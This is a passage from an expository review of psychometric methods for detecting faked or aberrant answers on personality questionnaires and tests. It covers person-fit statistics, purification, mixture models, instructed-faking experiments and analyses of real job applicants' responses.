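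The model can also be wrong about how the trait relates to the answer. Item response models usually assume that endorsement becomes more likely as the trait level rises, but some statements are endorsed most by people in the middle. Very tidy and very untidy people will both reject "I am about as tidy as most people", so rejecting a statement that most people accept is not a sign of aberrant responding on such a scale. Reimers, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics with Unfolding versus Dominance Response Models*, tested four statistics on simulated answers of this kind. Although the statistics needed no fitted item model, they detected less than 25% of the aberrant respondents, with slightly raised false-positive rates.

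### Contaminated estimates and how to repair them

Aberrant respondents also distort the estimates used to judge them. A cheater's trait estimate is too high, so the copied answers look less surprising. If many examinees cheat, the copied items also look easier than they are. In pilot runs for the purification study, when more than 30% of examinees had cheated, some items got negative discrimination estimates under the model with guessing, meaning that a correct answer was treated as a sign of low ability. As contamination increased, the false-positive rate of lz became too low under the Rasch model and too high under the model with guessing.

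Iterative purification repairs the trait estimate in the following steps:

1. Estimate the trait level from all the answers.
2. Set aside each answer that is too improbable at that level.
3. Estimate the trait level again from the remaining answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set of excluded answers stops changing.
5. Calculate lz for all the answers, including the excluded ones, at the final trait level.

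Suppose Frank takes the same eight-item test as Anna, Ben and Carla. He passes the two easiest items, fails the next four, and copies correct answers to the two hardest. His score of 4 gives an ability estimate of 0 and an lz of −2.15. At that ability, the two copied answers have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.12. The strictest of the study's three rules excludes answers with a probability below about 0.21, so it excludes both. The other six answers give an ability estimate of −1.47. At that ability, none of the six is improbable enough to exclude, and Frank's lz for all eight answers is −3.67.

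In the simulations, test-takers of average ability received the answers to the 4 hardest of 40 items in advance. Under the model with guessing, ordinary lz detected 31% of them. Purification raised this to 48% with the strictest rule and to 91% with the loosest, which excludes every answer with a probability below about 38%. When the 4 leaked items came at random from the harder half of the test, purification raised the detection rate from 8% to between 17% and 47%. False positives stayed near 5%.

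These results assume that the item parameters are known. When the program also estimated them, purification raised the false-positive rate for uncontaminated data from 4.8% to between 5.3% and 6.6%. It also removed less of the error in ability estimates as contamination grew. When 10% of examinees had cheated on 10% of the items, their ability estimates were too high by 1.49 on average, and purification reduced this to 0.80. When 30% had cheated, it reduced the average error only from 2.60 to 2.34.

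The most realistic simulation in the article mixes three kinds of aberrance, with 50 examinees of each kind among 1,000. Ordinary lz detected 33% of the aberrant examinees, with a false-positive rate of 4.0%. After purification with the loosest rule, it detected 49%, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Purification therefore raised the number of correct flags from about 49 to 74 and the number of false flags from about 34 to 49. About 60% of the flags were correct both with and without purification.

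A milder remedy is to give suspicious answers less weight. Reise (1995), in *Scoring method and the detection of person misfit*, simulated answers with item parameters from personality scales and found that lz often varied less than a standard normal variable. lz had the most power when he used a biweight estimate of the trait level, which gives little weight to items far from the person's level, where a slip or a lucky guess distorts the estimate most.

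Itaya and Hayashi (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory*, apply a similar idea to the items. Other researchers remove misfitting respondents before estimating item parameters, which discards information and uses the same data twice. In one of Itaya and Hayashi's two methods, everyone stays in the sample, but each person's influence on the estimates is multiplied by

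(probability of the person's answer pattern)^β

When β is 0, this is ordinary maximum likelihood and everyone counts equally. Larger values reduce the influence of improbable patterns. Carla's pattern is about 400 times less probable than Anna's, so it has about a twentieth as much influence when β = 0.5 and more than half as much when β = 0.1.

Itaya and Hayashi report that their methods outperformed existing ones in a range of simulations. The estimates are less precise when no respondents are aberrant, because honest respondents with unusual answer patterns also lose influence. The methods do not protect against uniform faking, which produces patterns as probable as honest ones.

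### Classifying people and classifying answers

In simulations, the hit rates of mixture models range from nearly perfect to only slightly better than guessing. Seitz and colleagues tested their three-class model of faking on simulated questionnaires with 30 items, seven response options and 1,500 people. They used ten combinations of class sizes, from three equal classes to a single class, and generated 30 data sets for each. When two or three classes were present, the model correctly classified 96.9% to 98.5% of the people in each class. It assigned 1.5% to 1.9% of the honest respondents to a faking class.

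Seitz and Ulitzsch tested their later model, which allows people to switch between the three strategies from item to item, on 50 simulated data sets, each with 500 people and 30 items. It classified 63.3% of individual answers correctly when it used response times and 58.5% when it did not. These averages include only the data sets for which the estimates converged, which were 49 with response times and 37 without.

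These percentages look even worse when compared with labelling every answer as honest. That would be right about 49% of the time, because Seitz and Ulitzsch based their simulation on estimates from real applicants, in which about that share of answers was honest.

The tasks in the two studies differ greatly in difficulty, because 30 answers from the same strategy contain far more information about that strategy than one answer does. Suppose that fakers and honest people are equally numerous, and that fakers choose a certain kind of option 60% of the time and honest people 40%. Classifying a person by a single answer is then right 60% of the time, while classifying by the majority of 30 such answers is right about 87% of the time. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the accuracy rises from 70% to about 99%. Seitz and Ulitzsch give essentially this explanation.

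The high person-level figures also come from favourable conditions. Seitz and colleagues generated the answers from the model they then fitted, so every simulated person followed one of the three strategies throughout. They also gave the model the exact desirability of each option and made it the same for everyone, whereas real applicants may disagree about what an employer wants.

Two other choices made the classes easier to separate. Seitz and colleagues drew the popularity of each response option independently for each class, so honest and faking respondents could have quite different preferences even on items where desirability plays little part. In reality, both groups read the same statement, and its wording should affect them similarly. The model also included simulated background variables for each person. For one of these, a difference of one standard deviation typically changed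 the odds between two classes by a factor of about seven.

In Seitz and Ulitzsch's simulation, one of these assumptions fails when people switch strategies. On these data, models that assign each person to one class classified only 51% to 52% of the answers correctly, barely more than the baseline. They greatly overestimated the share of answers that combine traits and faking, and underestimated the share of pure faking. So a model that is nearly perfect when people stick to one strategy can be almost useless for classifying single answers when people switch.

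### Classes that do not exist

A mixture model may also find several classes in a population that has only one. Seitz and colleagues checked for this by generating data from a single class. Depending on the class and the information criterion, the comparison wrongly favored the mixture model in 0 to 3 of the 30 data sets (at most 10%). With so few data sets, the true rate in the worst case could be well above 20%. These errors had little effect, however, because the model put almost no one in the extra classes. When everyone was honest, it put 99.7% of people in the honest class.

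A mixture model can find classes that don't exist if its other assumptions are wrong. *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model* (Alexeev, Templin and Cohen, 2011) simulated answers from a single class in which the items differed in discrimination. Rost's mixture model, which assumes that all items in a class discriminate equally, needed more than one class to fit these answers.

For example, suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a discrimination of 0.5 and the other of 2, leaving out the scaling constant. People at θ = 1 pass the first item 62% of the time and the second 88% of the time, so the second looks 1.5 logits easier. People at θ = −1 pass them 38% and 12% of the time, so the second looks 1.5 logits harder. The Rasch model cannot represent this reversal within one class, but it can fit the data better with two classes, one of mostly high scorers for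 whom the second item is easy and one of mostly low scorers for whom it is hard.

On a personality questionnaire, the first of these classes would look a lot like a group of fakers, because its members have high scores and find certain statements unusually easy to endorse. But those statements may simply be the ones that measure the trait best, and the people who endorse them may be honest and conscientious. An analyst can check for this by fitting a one-class model with a separate discrimination for each item. If that model fits as well as the mixture, the extra class is unnecessary.

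Seitz and colleagues' model lets discriminations differ, so it avoids this error. But they generated all their single-class data sets from special cases of the model they fitted. They did not simulate honest respondents who differ in how much they prefer extreme options, the group that an exploratory mixture is most likely to misclassify as fakers. The simulation therefore doesn't show how many of these respondents the model would assign to a faking class.

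## Experiments with people told to fake

Simulated fakers follow the researcher's model of faking exactly, but real people may not. In an instructed-faking experiment, researchers ask some participants to answer honestly and others to distort their answers, then count how many people in each group a method flags. Random assignment makes the groups' true traits similar on average, so differences between their answers should come from the instructions.

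### The US Army experiment

Zickar and Drasgow tested the likelihood-ratio index on the Assessment of Background and Life Experiences, a questionnaire that the US Army developed to predict which recruits would leave during their first term. They used six of its scales, which measure qualities such as emotional stability, work orientation and nondelinquency and have 16 to 21 items each.

The honest group had 324 people. Another 550, the ad-lib fakers, were told only to present themselves in a good light. A further 550, the coached fakers, received the same instruction and then feedback on three practice items. The researchers told everyone that the Army would not use their answers in decisions about them.

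Zickar and Drasgow estimated the model of honest answering from the answers of 3,000 recruits who completed the questionnaire when they entered the Army. Their model of faking was the half-unit shift on fakeable items. The Army kept the item wording secret, so Zickar and Drasgow could not judge from the content which items were fakeable. They counted an item as fakeable if the answers of 55 coached fakers differed significantly from those of 32 honest respondents. On average, 41% of the items on a scale met this criterion. They left these 87 people out of the main analysis so that they would not test the index on people who had helped to define it.

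Because each scale was short, they also combined the evidence from pairs of scales. At a 5% false-positive rate, the two-scale index detected on average 53% of the coached fakers and 26% of the ad-lib fakers. The questionnaire also had a social desirability scale, which counts how often a respondent picks the most flattering option on 13 items written for that purpose. At the same false-positive rate, this scale detected 62% of the coached fakers and 28% of the ad-lib fakers. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the index detected more fakers in both groups, with 30% of the coached and 9% of the ad-lib fakers, compared with 14% and 1% for the social desirability scale. The index no longer detected more coached fakers once the false-positive rate reached about 2%, but it still detected slightly more ad-lib fakers at 4%.

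The figures for 0.5% are imprecise. Half a percent of the 291 honest respondents in the main analysis is one or two people, and often no cut-off gave exactly that rate. In those cases, Zickar and Drasgow interpolated linearly between the nearest observed points, which they say underestimates hit rates. The social desirability scale has only 14 possible scores to use as cut-offs, so some of its disadvantage at this level may come from the interpolation.

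The index detected some fakers simply because their scores were high. Coached fakers scored about one standard deviation above the honest group, and ad-lib fakers about half a standard deviation above it. A simpler method would be to add up the scores on two scales and flag everyone above the level that 5% of honest people exceed. If scores are normally distributed and the two scales correlate at 0.52, the median for the six, this method would detect about 31% of coached fakers and 14% of ad-lib fakers. The index did clearly better than this rough benchmark, which suggests that the fakers' answer patterns also helped to identify them.

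Zickar and Drasgow nevertheless concluded that both the index and the social desirability scale were too weak for most operational uses. They attribute this partly to the items, which discriminated less well than those in typical simulations. Keeping all three response options separate did not help, perhaps because on many items too few people chose the lowest option for the models to estimate its probability well.

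### Why some faking was easier to detect

The coached fakers were easier to detect mainly because they exaggerated more. A larger shift on the fakeable items widens the gap between those items and the rest, as the approximation for partial faking predicts. The choice of fakeable items may also have helped, since Zickar and Drasgow identified them from coached fakers' answers. An ad-lib faker who exaggerated on other statements would fit the model less well.

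This coaching taught people which answers look good. Coaching on how to avoid detection could have the opposite effect, for example by teaching applicants to raise all their answers by a similar amount.

The index did worst on the two scales with the smallest share of fakeable items. Only 3 of the 20 nondelinquency items counted as fakeable, so the honest and faking models gave different probabilities for just three answers. Many honest people will give the flattering answer to all three. If 40% of them give it on each item, and the answers are independent, 6.4% give it on all three, so even the strictest rule based on those items alone would exceed a 5% false-positive rate. On such scales, Zickar and Drasgow often had no cut-off with a false-positive rate below 3%. They advise against using the index on one such scale alone, though combining it with a second scale appeared to solve the problem.

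Hit rates were highest on the work orientation and energy level scales, followed by emotional stability. About half the items on the work orientation and emotional stability scales were fakeable, which left enough other items for comparison. In the coached group, the cooperativeness scale did slightly worse than similar scales. It seemed to measure more than one trait, which the item response models did not account for.

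### How many flags are correct

The two-scale index catches 26% of ad-lib fakers at a 5% false-positive rate, the same as in the earlier theoretical example of partial faking. If 300 of 1,000 applicants fake, it flags 113 people, of whom 78 (about 69%) are fakers. If only 50 fake, it flags about 61, of whom 13 (about 21%) are fakers. The table gives these percentages for both methods and both groups of fakers.

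| Method | Fakers | False-positive rate | Hit rate | Correct flags if 30% fake | Correct flags if 5% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale index | Coached | 5% | 53% | 82% | 36% |
| Social desirability scale | Coached | 5% | 62% | 84% | 39% |
| Two-scale index | Ad-lib | 5% | 26% | 69% | 21% |
| Social desirability scale | Ad-lib | 5% | 28% | 71% | 23% |
| Two-scale index | Coached | 0.5% | 30% | 96% | 76% |
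| Social desirability scale | Coached | 0.5% | 14% | 92% | 60% |
| Two-scale index | Ad-lib | 0.5% | 9% | 89% | 49% |
| Social desirability scale | Ad-lib | 0.5% | 1% | 46% | 10% |

The stricter cut-off makes the index's flags much more reliable, but the index misses 273 of the 300 ad-lib fakers. Even at the 5% level, 25% of unflagged applicants are fakers, compared with 30% of all applicants.

Whether 69% is good enough depends on what the employer does with the people flagged. Asking all 113 to document a few of their claims would be a minor nuisance for the 35 honest ones, but rejecting all 113 would deny those 35 a job because of how they filled in a questionnaire. The employer can't easily correct the scores instead, because person-fit indices and exploratory faking classes do not readily provide trait scores adjusted for faking (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026, *When perceptions of social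 desirability differ*).

At a 5% false-positive rate, the social desirability scale is at least as good as the index in these data and much simpler to use, but it has other drawbacks. Guenole, Brown and Lim warn in *Can faking be measured with dedicated validity scales?* that scores on such scales partly reflect real traits such as conscientiousness, so correcting for them removes some genuine differences between people. An honest and unusually conscientious applicant may therefore be more likely than others to get a high score. Applicants can also learn to recognise the items. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues point out in *On the utility of indirect methods for detecting faking* that test takers cannot detect methods based on answer patterns, and that these methods require no changes to the questionnaire. Zickar and Drasgow make similar points but acknowledge that they compared their index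 with only one social desirability scale.

### Obvious and obscure items

Unlike the likelihood-ratio index, infit and outfit do not need a model of faking. Vidotto, Anselmi and colleagues (2018), in *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests*, tested both statistics on 267 students at the University of Padua. The questionnaire measured alexithymia, difficulty recognising and expressing one's emotions. They chose this trait because few people know what it is, which should make it hard to fake on items whose purpose is unclear.

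Twenty-four psychotherapists sorted the 27 items by how obvious their purpose was. They judged 21 to be overt, such as "I clearly recognize the emotions I feel", and 6 to be covert, such as "My physical sensations confuse me". All the students imagined applying for an attractive job. The 133 in the faking condition had to answer as the ideal candidate would, who was described as emotionally detached and imperturbable.

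The 134 students in the "sincere" condition were also told to answer as the ideal candidate, but their instructions described that candidate as well organised and spontaneous. Some of them may have exaggerated how openly they express their feelings, so the share of this group that a method flags only approximates its false-positive rate.

The fakers scored 1.01 logits higher than the sincere group on the overt items and 0.59 logits higher on the covert ones. The covert items were therefore harder to fake, but faking still raised scores on them substantially. Vidotto and colleagues contrast this with a 1996 experiment in which people trying to appear honest raised their scores on an overt integrity test but not on a covert one. The developers of that covert test had designed it to be covert, whereas in Vidotto and colleagues' study psychotherapists only labelled existing items as overt or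 covert.

Infit and outfit compare each person with the majority, so Vidotto and colleagues kept the fakers rare. They created 500 samples, each with all 134 sincere students and 5 randomly chosen fakers, and flagged anyone whose infit or outfit exceeded 2. On the overt items, each statistic flagged about 36% of the fakers, compared with 6.0% of the sincere group for infit and 4.5% for outfit. On the covert items, the statistics flagged about 19% of the fakers and 5% of the sincere group. (The article gives an odds ratio of 2.27 for infit on the overt items, but its own percentages imply about 8.7.)

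With outfit on the overt items, this amounts to flagging roughly 1.8 of the 5 fakers and 6 of the 134 sincere students in an average sample, so fewer than one flag in four is correct. With a higher share of fakers, more of the flags would be correct if the hit rate stayed the same. But the hit rate might fall, because the fakers would then help to define what counts as normal.

The hit rate may also depend on the unusual profile the fakers had to imitate. The item locations estimated from the two groups correlated at only 0.40 for the overt items, compared with 0.92 for the covert items, so an overt statement that was hard for sincere students to endorse was often easy for fakers. The fakers also used the response scale differently. Their thresholds for moving from "never" to "always" spanned 1.8 logits, compared with 3.5 in the sincere group, though an honest preference for extreme options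 could produce a similarly narrow span.

Vidotto and colleagues' second method compares each person's trait estimates from the overt and covert items. In 72 of the 133 fakers (54%), the difference was significantly larger than the sincere group's average. This detection rate is higher than those of infit and outfit, but the article gives no false-positive rate, which was probably very high. According to the reported effect sizes, a difference only 0.15 standard deviations above the sincere average could count as significant. If the differences in the sincere group follow a normal curve, about 44% of those students would also exceed that level.

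If both groups' scores are normally distributed, the reported averages and test results suggest that a cut-off flagging 5% of the sincere students would detect only roughly 11% of the fakers. Six covert items are too few to provide a precise standard of comparison, so the method's two estimates often differ widely by chance.

In the master's thesis *Using Appropriateness Measurement to Detect Realistic Faking of Personality Tests*, Holt (2002) compared people instructed to answer honestly with people instructed to fake. Holt used Z3 (another name for lz) and F2, described in the thesis as the two most popular indices. The groups' average scores differed, so the instructions had an effect, but neither index detected the distortion.

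Theory predicts this result if the fakers shifted their answers to easy and hard statements by similar amounts. The students in Padua had to imitate a specific, rather odd candidate, which disturbed the usual order of the statements from easy to hard. Ordinary attempts to look good may disturb that order much less.

### Mixture models with known fakers

An experiment can also test whether the classes in a mixture model correspond to honest and faking people. In one experiment, 347 undergraduates imagined a military induction and answered a personality inventory, either honestly or faking as instructed. Mixed Rasch models of a scale of socially desirable responding yielded two or three classes, depending on the analysis. In both cases, class membership differed significantly between the honest and faking groups. Adding class membership to the standard score on a validity scale also improved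 the identification of fakers.

A significant difference does not guarantee accurate classification. Suppose that half of the 347 students faked and that one class contained 60% of the fakers and 45% of the honest students. The difference would be significant at the 1% level, but labeling everyone in that class a faker would classify only about 57% of the students correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The advantage over the validity scale is more encouraging, because it suggests that the pattern of answers contained information that was not in the total score.

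Mahmoudian (2024), in *Detection of Faking Responses in the Big Five Personality Inventory*, fitted mixed Rasch models to the answers of 748 students at an Iranian university. The students completed a 60-item questionnaire measuring neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. 382 of them were told to answer honestly, and the other 366 were told to answer as applicants for a post such as lecturer or senior manager, in a way that would guarantee them the job. The best model had three classes for extraversion and two for each of the other traits, which Mahmoudian interpreted as honest and faking.

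The class sizes cast doubt on that interpretation. Although 49% of the students were told to fake, the supposed faking class contained only 26% of the sample for neuroticism, 28% for openness and 25% for conscientiousness. Even if everyone in those classes had been a faker, each class would have missed 43% to 50% of the fakers. Mahmoudian knew which group each student was in but does not report how many students the model classified correctly.

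The class labels are also questionable. For every trait with two classes, including neuroticism, Mahmoudian labelled the class with the higher average as the faking class. But neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, so a job applicant has reason to lower that score, and the students told to fake did average slightly lower on it than the honest group. On most neuroticism items, the supposed fakers' most likely answer was the middle option, "no opinion", which looks more like a response style than an attempt to impress.

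There may also have been little faking to detect. The average conscientiousness score was 45.81 in the faking group and 45.66 in the honest group, a negligible difference given a standard deviation of about 6. In the Army experiment, even the ad-lib fakers raised their scores by about half a standard deviation. Either many of the Iranian students ignored the instructions, or they had little idea which answers an employer would prefer.

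Guenole and colleagues used a mixture model to estimate how many people ignore instructions to fake. Their 516 participants completed the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding twice. They were asked to answer honestly one time and as if trying to get a job they really wanted the other time. This 40-item questionnaire measures self-deceptive enhancement, a flattering view of oneself that the person believes, and impression management, which is deliberate. One impression-management item is "I always declare everything at customs".

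The researchers defined the model's two classes in advance. Compliers could raise their scores when asked to fake, while non-compliers had the same average scores both times. The model classified 69.4% of participants as compliers and 30.6% as non-compliers. It separated the classes clearly, with an entropy index of 0.88, and fitted better than a one-class model. Among non-compliers, the trait levels estimated from the two sittings correlated at about 1, as they should if people answer the same way twice. Among compliers, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.20, so their faked scores were poor predictors of their honest ones.

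The researchers had no independent record of who had complied with the instructions, so they could not calculate a hit rate. The model could also compare each person's faked answers with their honest ones, which employers cannot do.

Faking appeared to raise the two scores by 1.2 and 1.3 standard deviations when everyone was placed in one class, but by 2.2 and 2.3 among compliers alone. Experiments that treat everyone in the faking condition as a faker may therefore underestimate both the effect of faking and the power to detect it. Nobody knows how many people in the Army's ad-lib group answered honestly, but if 30.6% did, and the index flagged 5% of them, its hit rate among those who faked would have been about 35% instead of 26%.

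### How instructed faking differs from faking for gain

Experiments that instruct people to fake show how people can change their scores when they try, and whether a method can detect the faking. Researchers cannot use them to estimate how many applicants fake, because they decide how many participants receive the instruction.

The participants also have nothing at stake. Researchers usually ask them to imagine applying for a job, which *Deriving a Study Design to Examine the Frame of Reference Effect* describes as a way to create a motive to fake and make the faking as natural as possible. But no real employer will check their references or dismiss them for lying. Zickar and Drasgow cite research in which people distorted their answers less on verifiable items. Real applicants may therefore exaggerate on fewer items and by smaller amounts, which would make them harder to detect. However,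 honest answers to the verifiable items would create the inconsistency that the likelihood-ratio index is designed to detect.

Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it also makes the fakers unlike those in real hiring. In an experiment, people with high and low trait levels are equally likely to be told to fake. A reviewer of Zickar and Drasgow's article pointed out that in real hiring, someone who already has the desired quality has less reason to fake. If most fakers start with low trait levels, many will end up with ordinary scores, and a method that relies partly on high scores will miss them.

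Real applicants may also disagree more about what looks good. Everyone told to fake in Padua got the same description of the ideal candidate, which should make their answers more alike and a faking class easier to find. Guenole and colleagues instead let participants imagine any job they wanted, reasoning that a single job would suit some people better than others and might leave some with little interest in faking.

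The honest group in an experiment may also differ from honest applicants. In the Army data, the honest experimental group's average scores differed by a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation from those of recruits who took the questionnaire on entering service. Neither group's answers would affect decisions about them. Honest people who badly want a job may differ more from the experimental group. A cut-off that flags 5% of honest participants in an experiment could therefore flag a different share of honest applicants.

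## What the models find in job applicants' answers

Real applicants have a reason to fake, unlike people who only imagine applying for a job. But researchers don't know which applicants faked, so they can't calculate a hit rate or a false-positive rate from the answers. They fit a model and check whether the people in its "faking" class differ from the others in the ways they would expect fakers to.

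A field study, *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998), found significantly more distortion among job applicants than among people who already had the job. Applicants also differed from one another in how much they distorted their answers. *Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of people tested under both high and low stakes, which found that faking shifts average scores by at least half a standard deviation.

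Faking also makes scores on different traits correlate more strongly. In *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) found correlations of 0.52 to 0.81 between five broad personality traits in a sample of applicants, compared with the usual 0.17 to 0.43 in research settings. Such group differences are good evidence that faking occurs, but they don't show which applicants faked.

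### Naming classes after the fact

In 2004, Zickar, Gibby and Robie used data from applicants, incumbents and an experiment, and found honest, slight-faking and extreme-faking classes among the applicants. The classes differed only in their thresholds, so they may represent some other response tendency, such as a preference for extreme options, as Seitz and colleagues object.

Comparing applicants with incumbents can help to decide whether the "extreme faking" class reflects faking or a response style. Response styles, such as a preference for extreme options, are stable over time and across traits, according to Seitz. If the class reflects a response style, it should be about equally common in both groups. If it reflects the desire to get a job, it should be much more common among applicants. For example, if 40% of applicants and 30% of incumbents fell into the class, applying for the job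 would explain only the difference of 10 percentage points, and the other 30 would need another explanation. Some incumbents may fake too, perhaps because they expect their manager to see the results, so finding a few of them in the class would not refute the "faking" label.

### Three groups of German applicants

Seitz and colleagues defined their classes in advance and applied the model to three sets of real applications, which a German testing company supplied. The applicants answered 31 items on emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness.

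| Job | Applicants | Traits only | Traits and faking | Faking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank apprentice | 3,046 | 38.4% | 52.0% | 9.6% |
| Police trainee | 1,824 | 44.0% | 46.8% | 9.2% |
| Insurance agent | 2,007 | 27.0% | 57.4% | 15.6% |

The two faking classes together contain between 56% and 73% of the applicants, about twice the usual estimate of 30%. The gap may be partly due to differing definitions of faking. Seitz cites a randomized response survey in which an estimated 56% of applicants exaggerated their good points but only 17% made outright false claims. The faking-only class is closer in size to the group that made false claims. Still, an employer who rejected everyone in either faking class would reject most of the applicants.

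In all three data sets, the model with classes fitted better than models without them, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also predicted the correlations between items more accurately. Among the insurance applicants, the typical error in these correlations was 0.121 for a model with traits alone, 0.072 with a continuous faking dimension added, and 0.061 with classes added as well. For the police applicants, the corresponding errors were 0.101, 0.064 and 0.059, so most of the improvement came from the faking dimension.

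None of the models in this comparison allowed for a preference for extreme options, so the better fit is evidence that applicants answer in different ways, but not that faking explains the difference.

### Checking the classes against other information

The applicants had also taken integrity and intelligence tests. People with higher scores on either test were more likely to be in the traits-only class. For each additional standard deviation in integrity score, the odds of being in the traits-only class rather than the class that combines traits and faking rose by a factor of about 4.3 among bank applicants, 2.1 among police applicants and 1.5 among insurance applicants. For intelligence, the factors were 3.7, 2.1 and 1.8, in the same order.

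Less intelligent applicants were more likely to be in the faking-only class. This fits Seitz and colleagues' suggestion that some people fake to make up for poor results elsewhere in the selection process. But the model used the integrity and intelligence scores to help assign people to classes, so these links are not an independent check. Achievement motivation predicted faking among the police applicants but not among the others.

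Seitz and colleagues also compared the classes' average answers. On items where the highest option was the most desirable, the faking-only class gave the highest answers and the traits-only class the lowest. On items where a middle option was the most desirable, the averages hardly differed. Fakers should produce this pattern, but so could honest people who prefer extreme options, at least roughly. They would agree strongly with statements that most people endorse, while their answers to more divisive statements would fall at both ends of the scale and average out near the middle. The spread of answers on the middle-option items would distinguish the two groups better, because fakers should choose the middle and extreme responders the ends.

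The most convincing check used data from 306 people who had answered the same items for career counselling, where faking would only get them worse advice. Seitz and colleagues kept the item parameters from the insurance data and re-estimated the class sizes for this group. The traits-only class rose from 27.0% to 80.7%, and the faking-only class fell from 15.6% to 0.8%. Such a large change would be hard to explain if the classes represented only a stable response style.

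However, the two samples contained different people, and the counselling clients may have been less conscientious or less emotionally stable than the insurance applicants. If so, the model could have misclassified lower trait levels as honesty. If all 306 people answered honestly, the model wrongly attributed some faking to about 19% of them, which gives a rough estimate of its false-positive rate.

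### The same applicants under different models

Seitz and Ulitzsch reanalysed the answers of the 1,824 police applicants using the model that lets people change strategy from item to item and takes response times into account. They compared it with a fixed-class model that included neither response times nor the integrity, motivation and intelligence scores. The table shows their estimates alongside the earlier ones.

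| Model | Unit | Traits only | Traits and faking | Faking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classes, with other test scores | Applicants | 44.0% | 46.8% | 9.2% |
| Fixed classes, answers only | Applicants | 48.7% | 47.0% | 4.2% |
| Switching allowed, with response times | Answers | 48.6% | 25.9% | 25.5% |

The share of honest answering barely changes, but the share of pure faking varies by a factor of six. Some of this variation comes from the different units, because a person who fakes a quarter of their answers contributes to the last row without being a pure faker. But the two fixed-class models also disagree. The faking-only class is less than half as large without the other test scores, and the 95% credible intervals do not overlap (3.2% to 5.3% without the scores, 6.8% to 11.8% with them).

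The switching model fitted the answers much better than the fixed-class model, but it also used response times, so the gain may not come entirely from allowing people to switch. To separate the two effects, Seitz and Ulitzsch tried a switching model without response times and a fixed-class model with them, but neither model's estimates settled on a stable solution.

In the switching model, 632 applicants used all three strategies at least once and 561 used two. The other 631 (34.6%) kept to one strategy throughout, with 614 in the traits-only class and 17 in the faking-only class. Seitz and Ulitzsch conclude that people who answered honestly usually did so on every item. Their counts support this only weakly, because 41% of the 1,491 applicants with at least one answer labelled as honest had every answer labelled that way.

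The share of answers in the faking-only class also varied between items, from 8.0% to 51.6%. Seitz and Ulitzsch suggest looking for item features that lead to more faking, so that test developers could avoid them.

Response times also differed between the strategies. The median was 4.74 seconds for pure faking, 5.86 for honest answers and 6.50 for answers that combined traits and faking. The model's assumptions guaranteed that combined answers would take longer, but not that pure faking would be quicker, so the second result is more informative. A single quick answer is still very weak evidence of faking. Honest people may also answer quickly when they have no doubt about a statement, and the medians for pure faking and honest answering are only about a second apart, while individual times typically differ from their class median by more than two seconds.

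### Labelling individual applicants

The choice of model matters a great deal to an individual applicant. If the police wanted to exclude only people who ignored their real traits throughout, they would exclude about 168 applicants under the first model in the table, 77 under the second and 17 under the third. About 803, 888 and 614 applicants, respectively, count as entirely honest. So at least about 270 applicants count as honest throughout under the second model but as faking some answers under the third.

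A high membership probability doesn't guarantee that an applicant would stay in the same class under a different model. Under the first model, the average probability that a police applicant belonged to the assigned class was about 95%, but the calculation assumes that the model is correct and that nobody switches classes. Seitz and colleagues propose warning employers when an applicant very probably belongs to the faking-only class, because the ordinary trait scores are then unlikely to be valid. This is sensible if the classification is reliable, but with these data it would be wise to check first whether the applicant still belongs to that class under a different model.

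Labels for individual answers need even more caution. Because the switching model accounts for a person's general inclination to fake, it can label all 31 of an applicant's answers honest when that inclination is low, even if the applicant exaggerated on one or two.

### Applicants to an American retailer

Brown and Böckenholt analysed 762 applications for analytical jobs, such as accountant and logistics specialist, at a large American retail company. The applicants had completed a personality questionnaire with 230 statements, but the company had kept only the scores on the questionnaire's 32 scales. The model therefore had to classify whole scales, such as "worrying" or "detail conscious", as real or ideal.

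A fixed-class model put 59% of applicants in the real class and 41% in the ideal class. It fitted decisively better than a model with a continuous faking dimension by the AIC, but worse by the BIC. A model that let applicants give real scores on some scales and ideal scores on others improved the fit far more. It lowered the AIC by 1,584 points, whereas moving from the continuous model to fixed classes lowered it by 72. In this model, 51% of the scale scores were ideal.

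Seitz and Ulitzsch point out that this agrees well with their finding that about half of all answers involved some faking. But the two models differ on how faking is distributed. In Brown and Böckenholt's model, people varied little in their tendency to edit. An applicant one standard deviation below the average edited about 34% of the scales, and an applicant one standard deviation above it edited about 68%. Even an applicant two standard deviations below the average had less than one chance in 1,000 of leaving all 32 scales unedited. Under that model almost nobody was entirely honest, whereas the switching model labelled a third of the police applicants as honest throughout. The studies differed in their jobs, countries, questionnaires and units of analysis, but an employer can't assume that a large group of fully honest applicants exists just because half of all answers are honest.

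The ability tests provide the best check on Brown and Böckenholt's classes. If they answer honestly, people who are good with numbers should be more likely to say they like working with data. The standardized effect of numerical ability on the "data rational" scale was 0.40 when the model classified the scale score as real, and 0.09 when it classified the score as ideal. The corresponding effects of verbal ability on a scale about critical evaluation were 0.35 and 0.07.

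These differences could be partly artificial, because the model used the personality scores to form the classes. If it had only split honest people into high and low scorers, the relationship between their scores and ability would have weakened in both groups. Splitting normally distributed scores at the median would reduce an effect of 0.40 to roughly 0.16 in each half, but the effect stayed at 0.40 in one class and almost vanished in the other. A ceiling on the questionnaire scores could weaken the effect further among high scorers, but faking seems the better explanation.

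Brown and Böckenholt also used expert ratings to grade each attribute as less relevant, important or critical for the jobs. Each step up this scale multiplied the odds of editing by 1.55, so the odds were about 2.4 times as high for critical attributes as for less relevant ones. Fakers would probably concentrate on what the employer wants. But people who are careful with details are also more likely to become accountants, so some of the high scores on critical attributes may be honest.

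The questionnaire's social desirability scale gave less decisive results, because it predicted the tendency to edit answers (standardized effect 0.41) about as strongly as it predicted real agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Women scored higher than men on real agreeableness and lower on real emotional stability, as in samples with no job at stake. These differences support the model's estimates of the real traits but give little evidence of who faked.

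### Person fit in real samples

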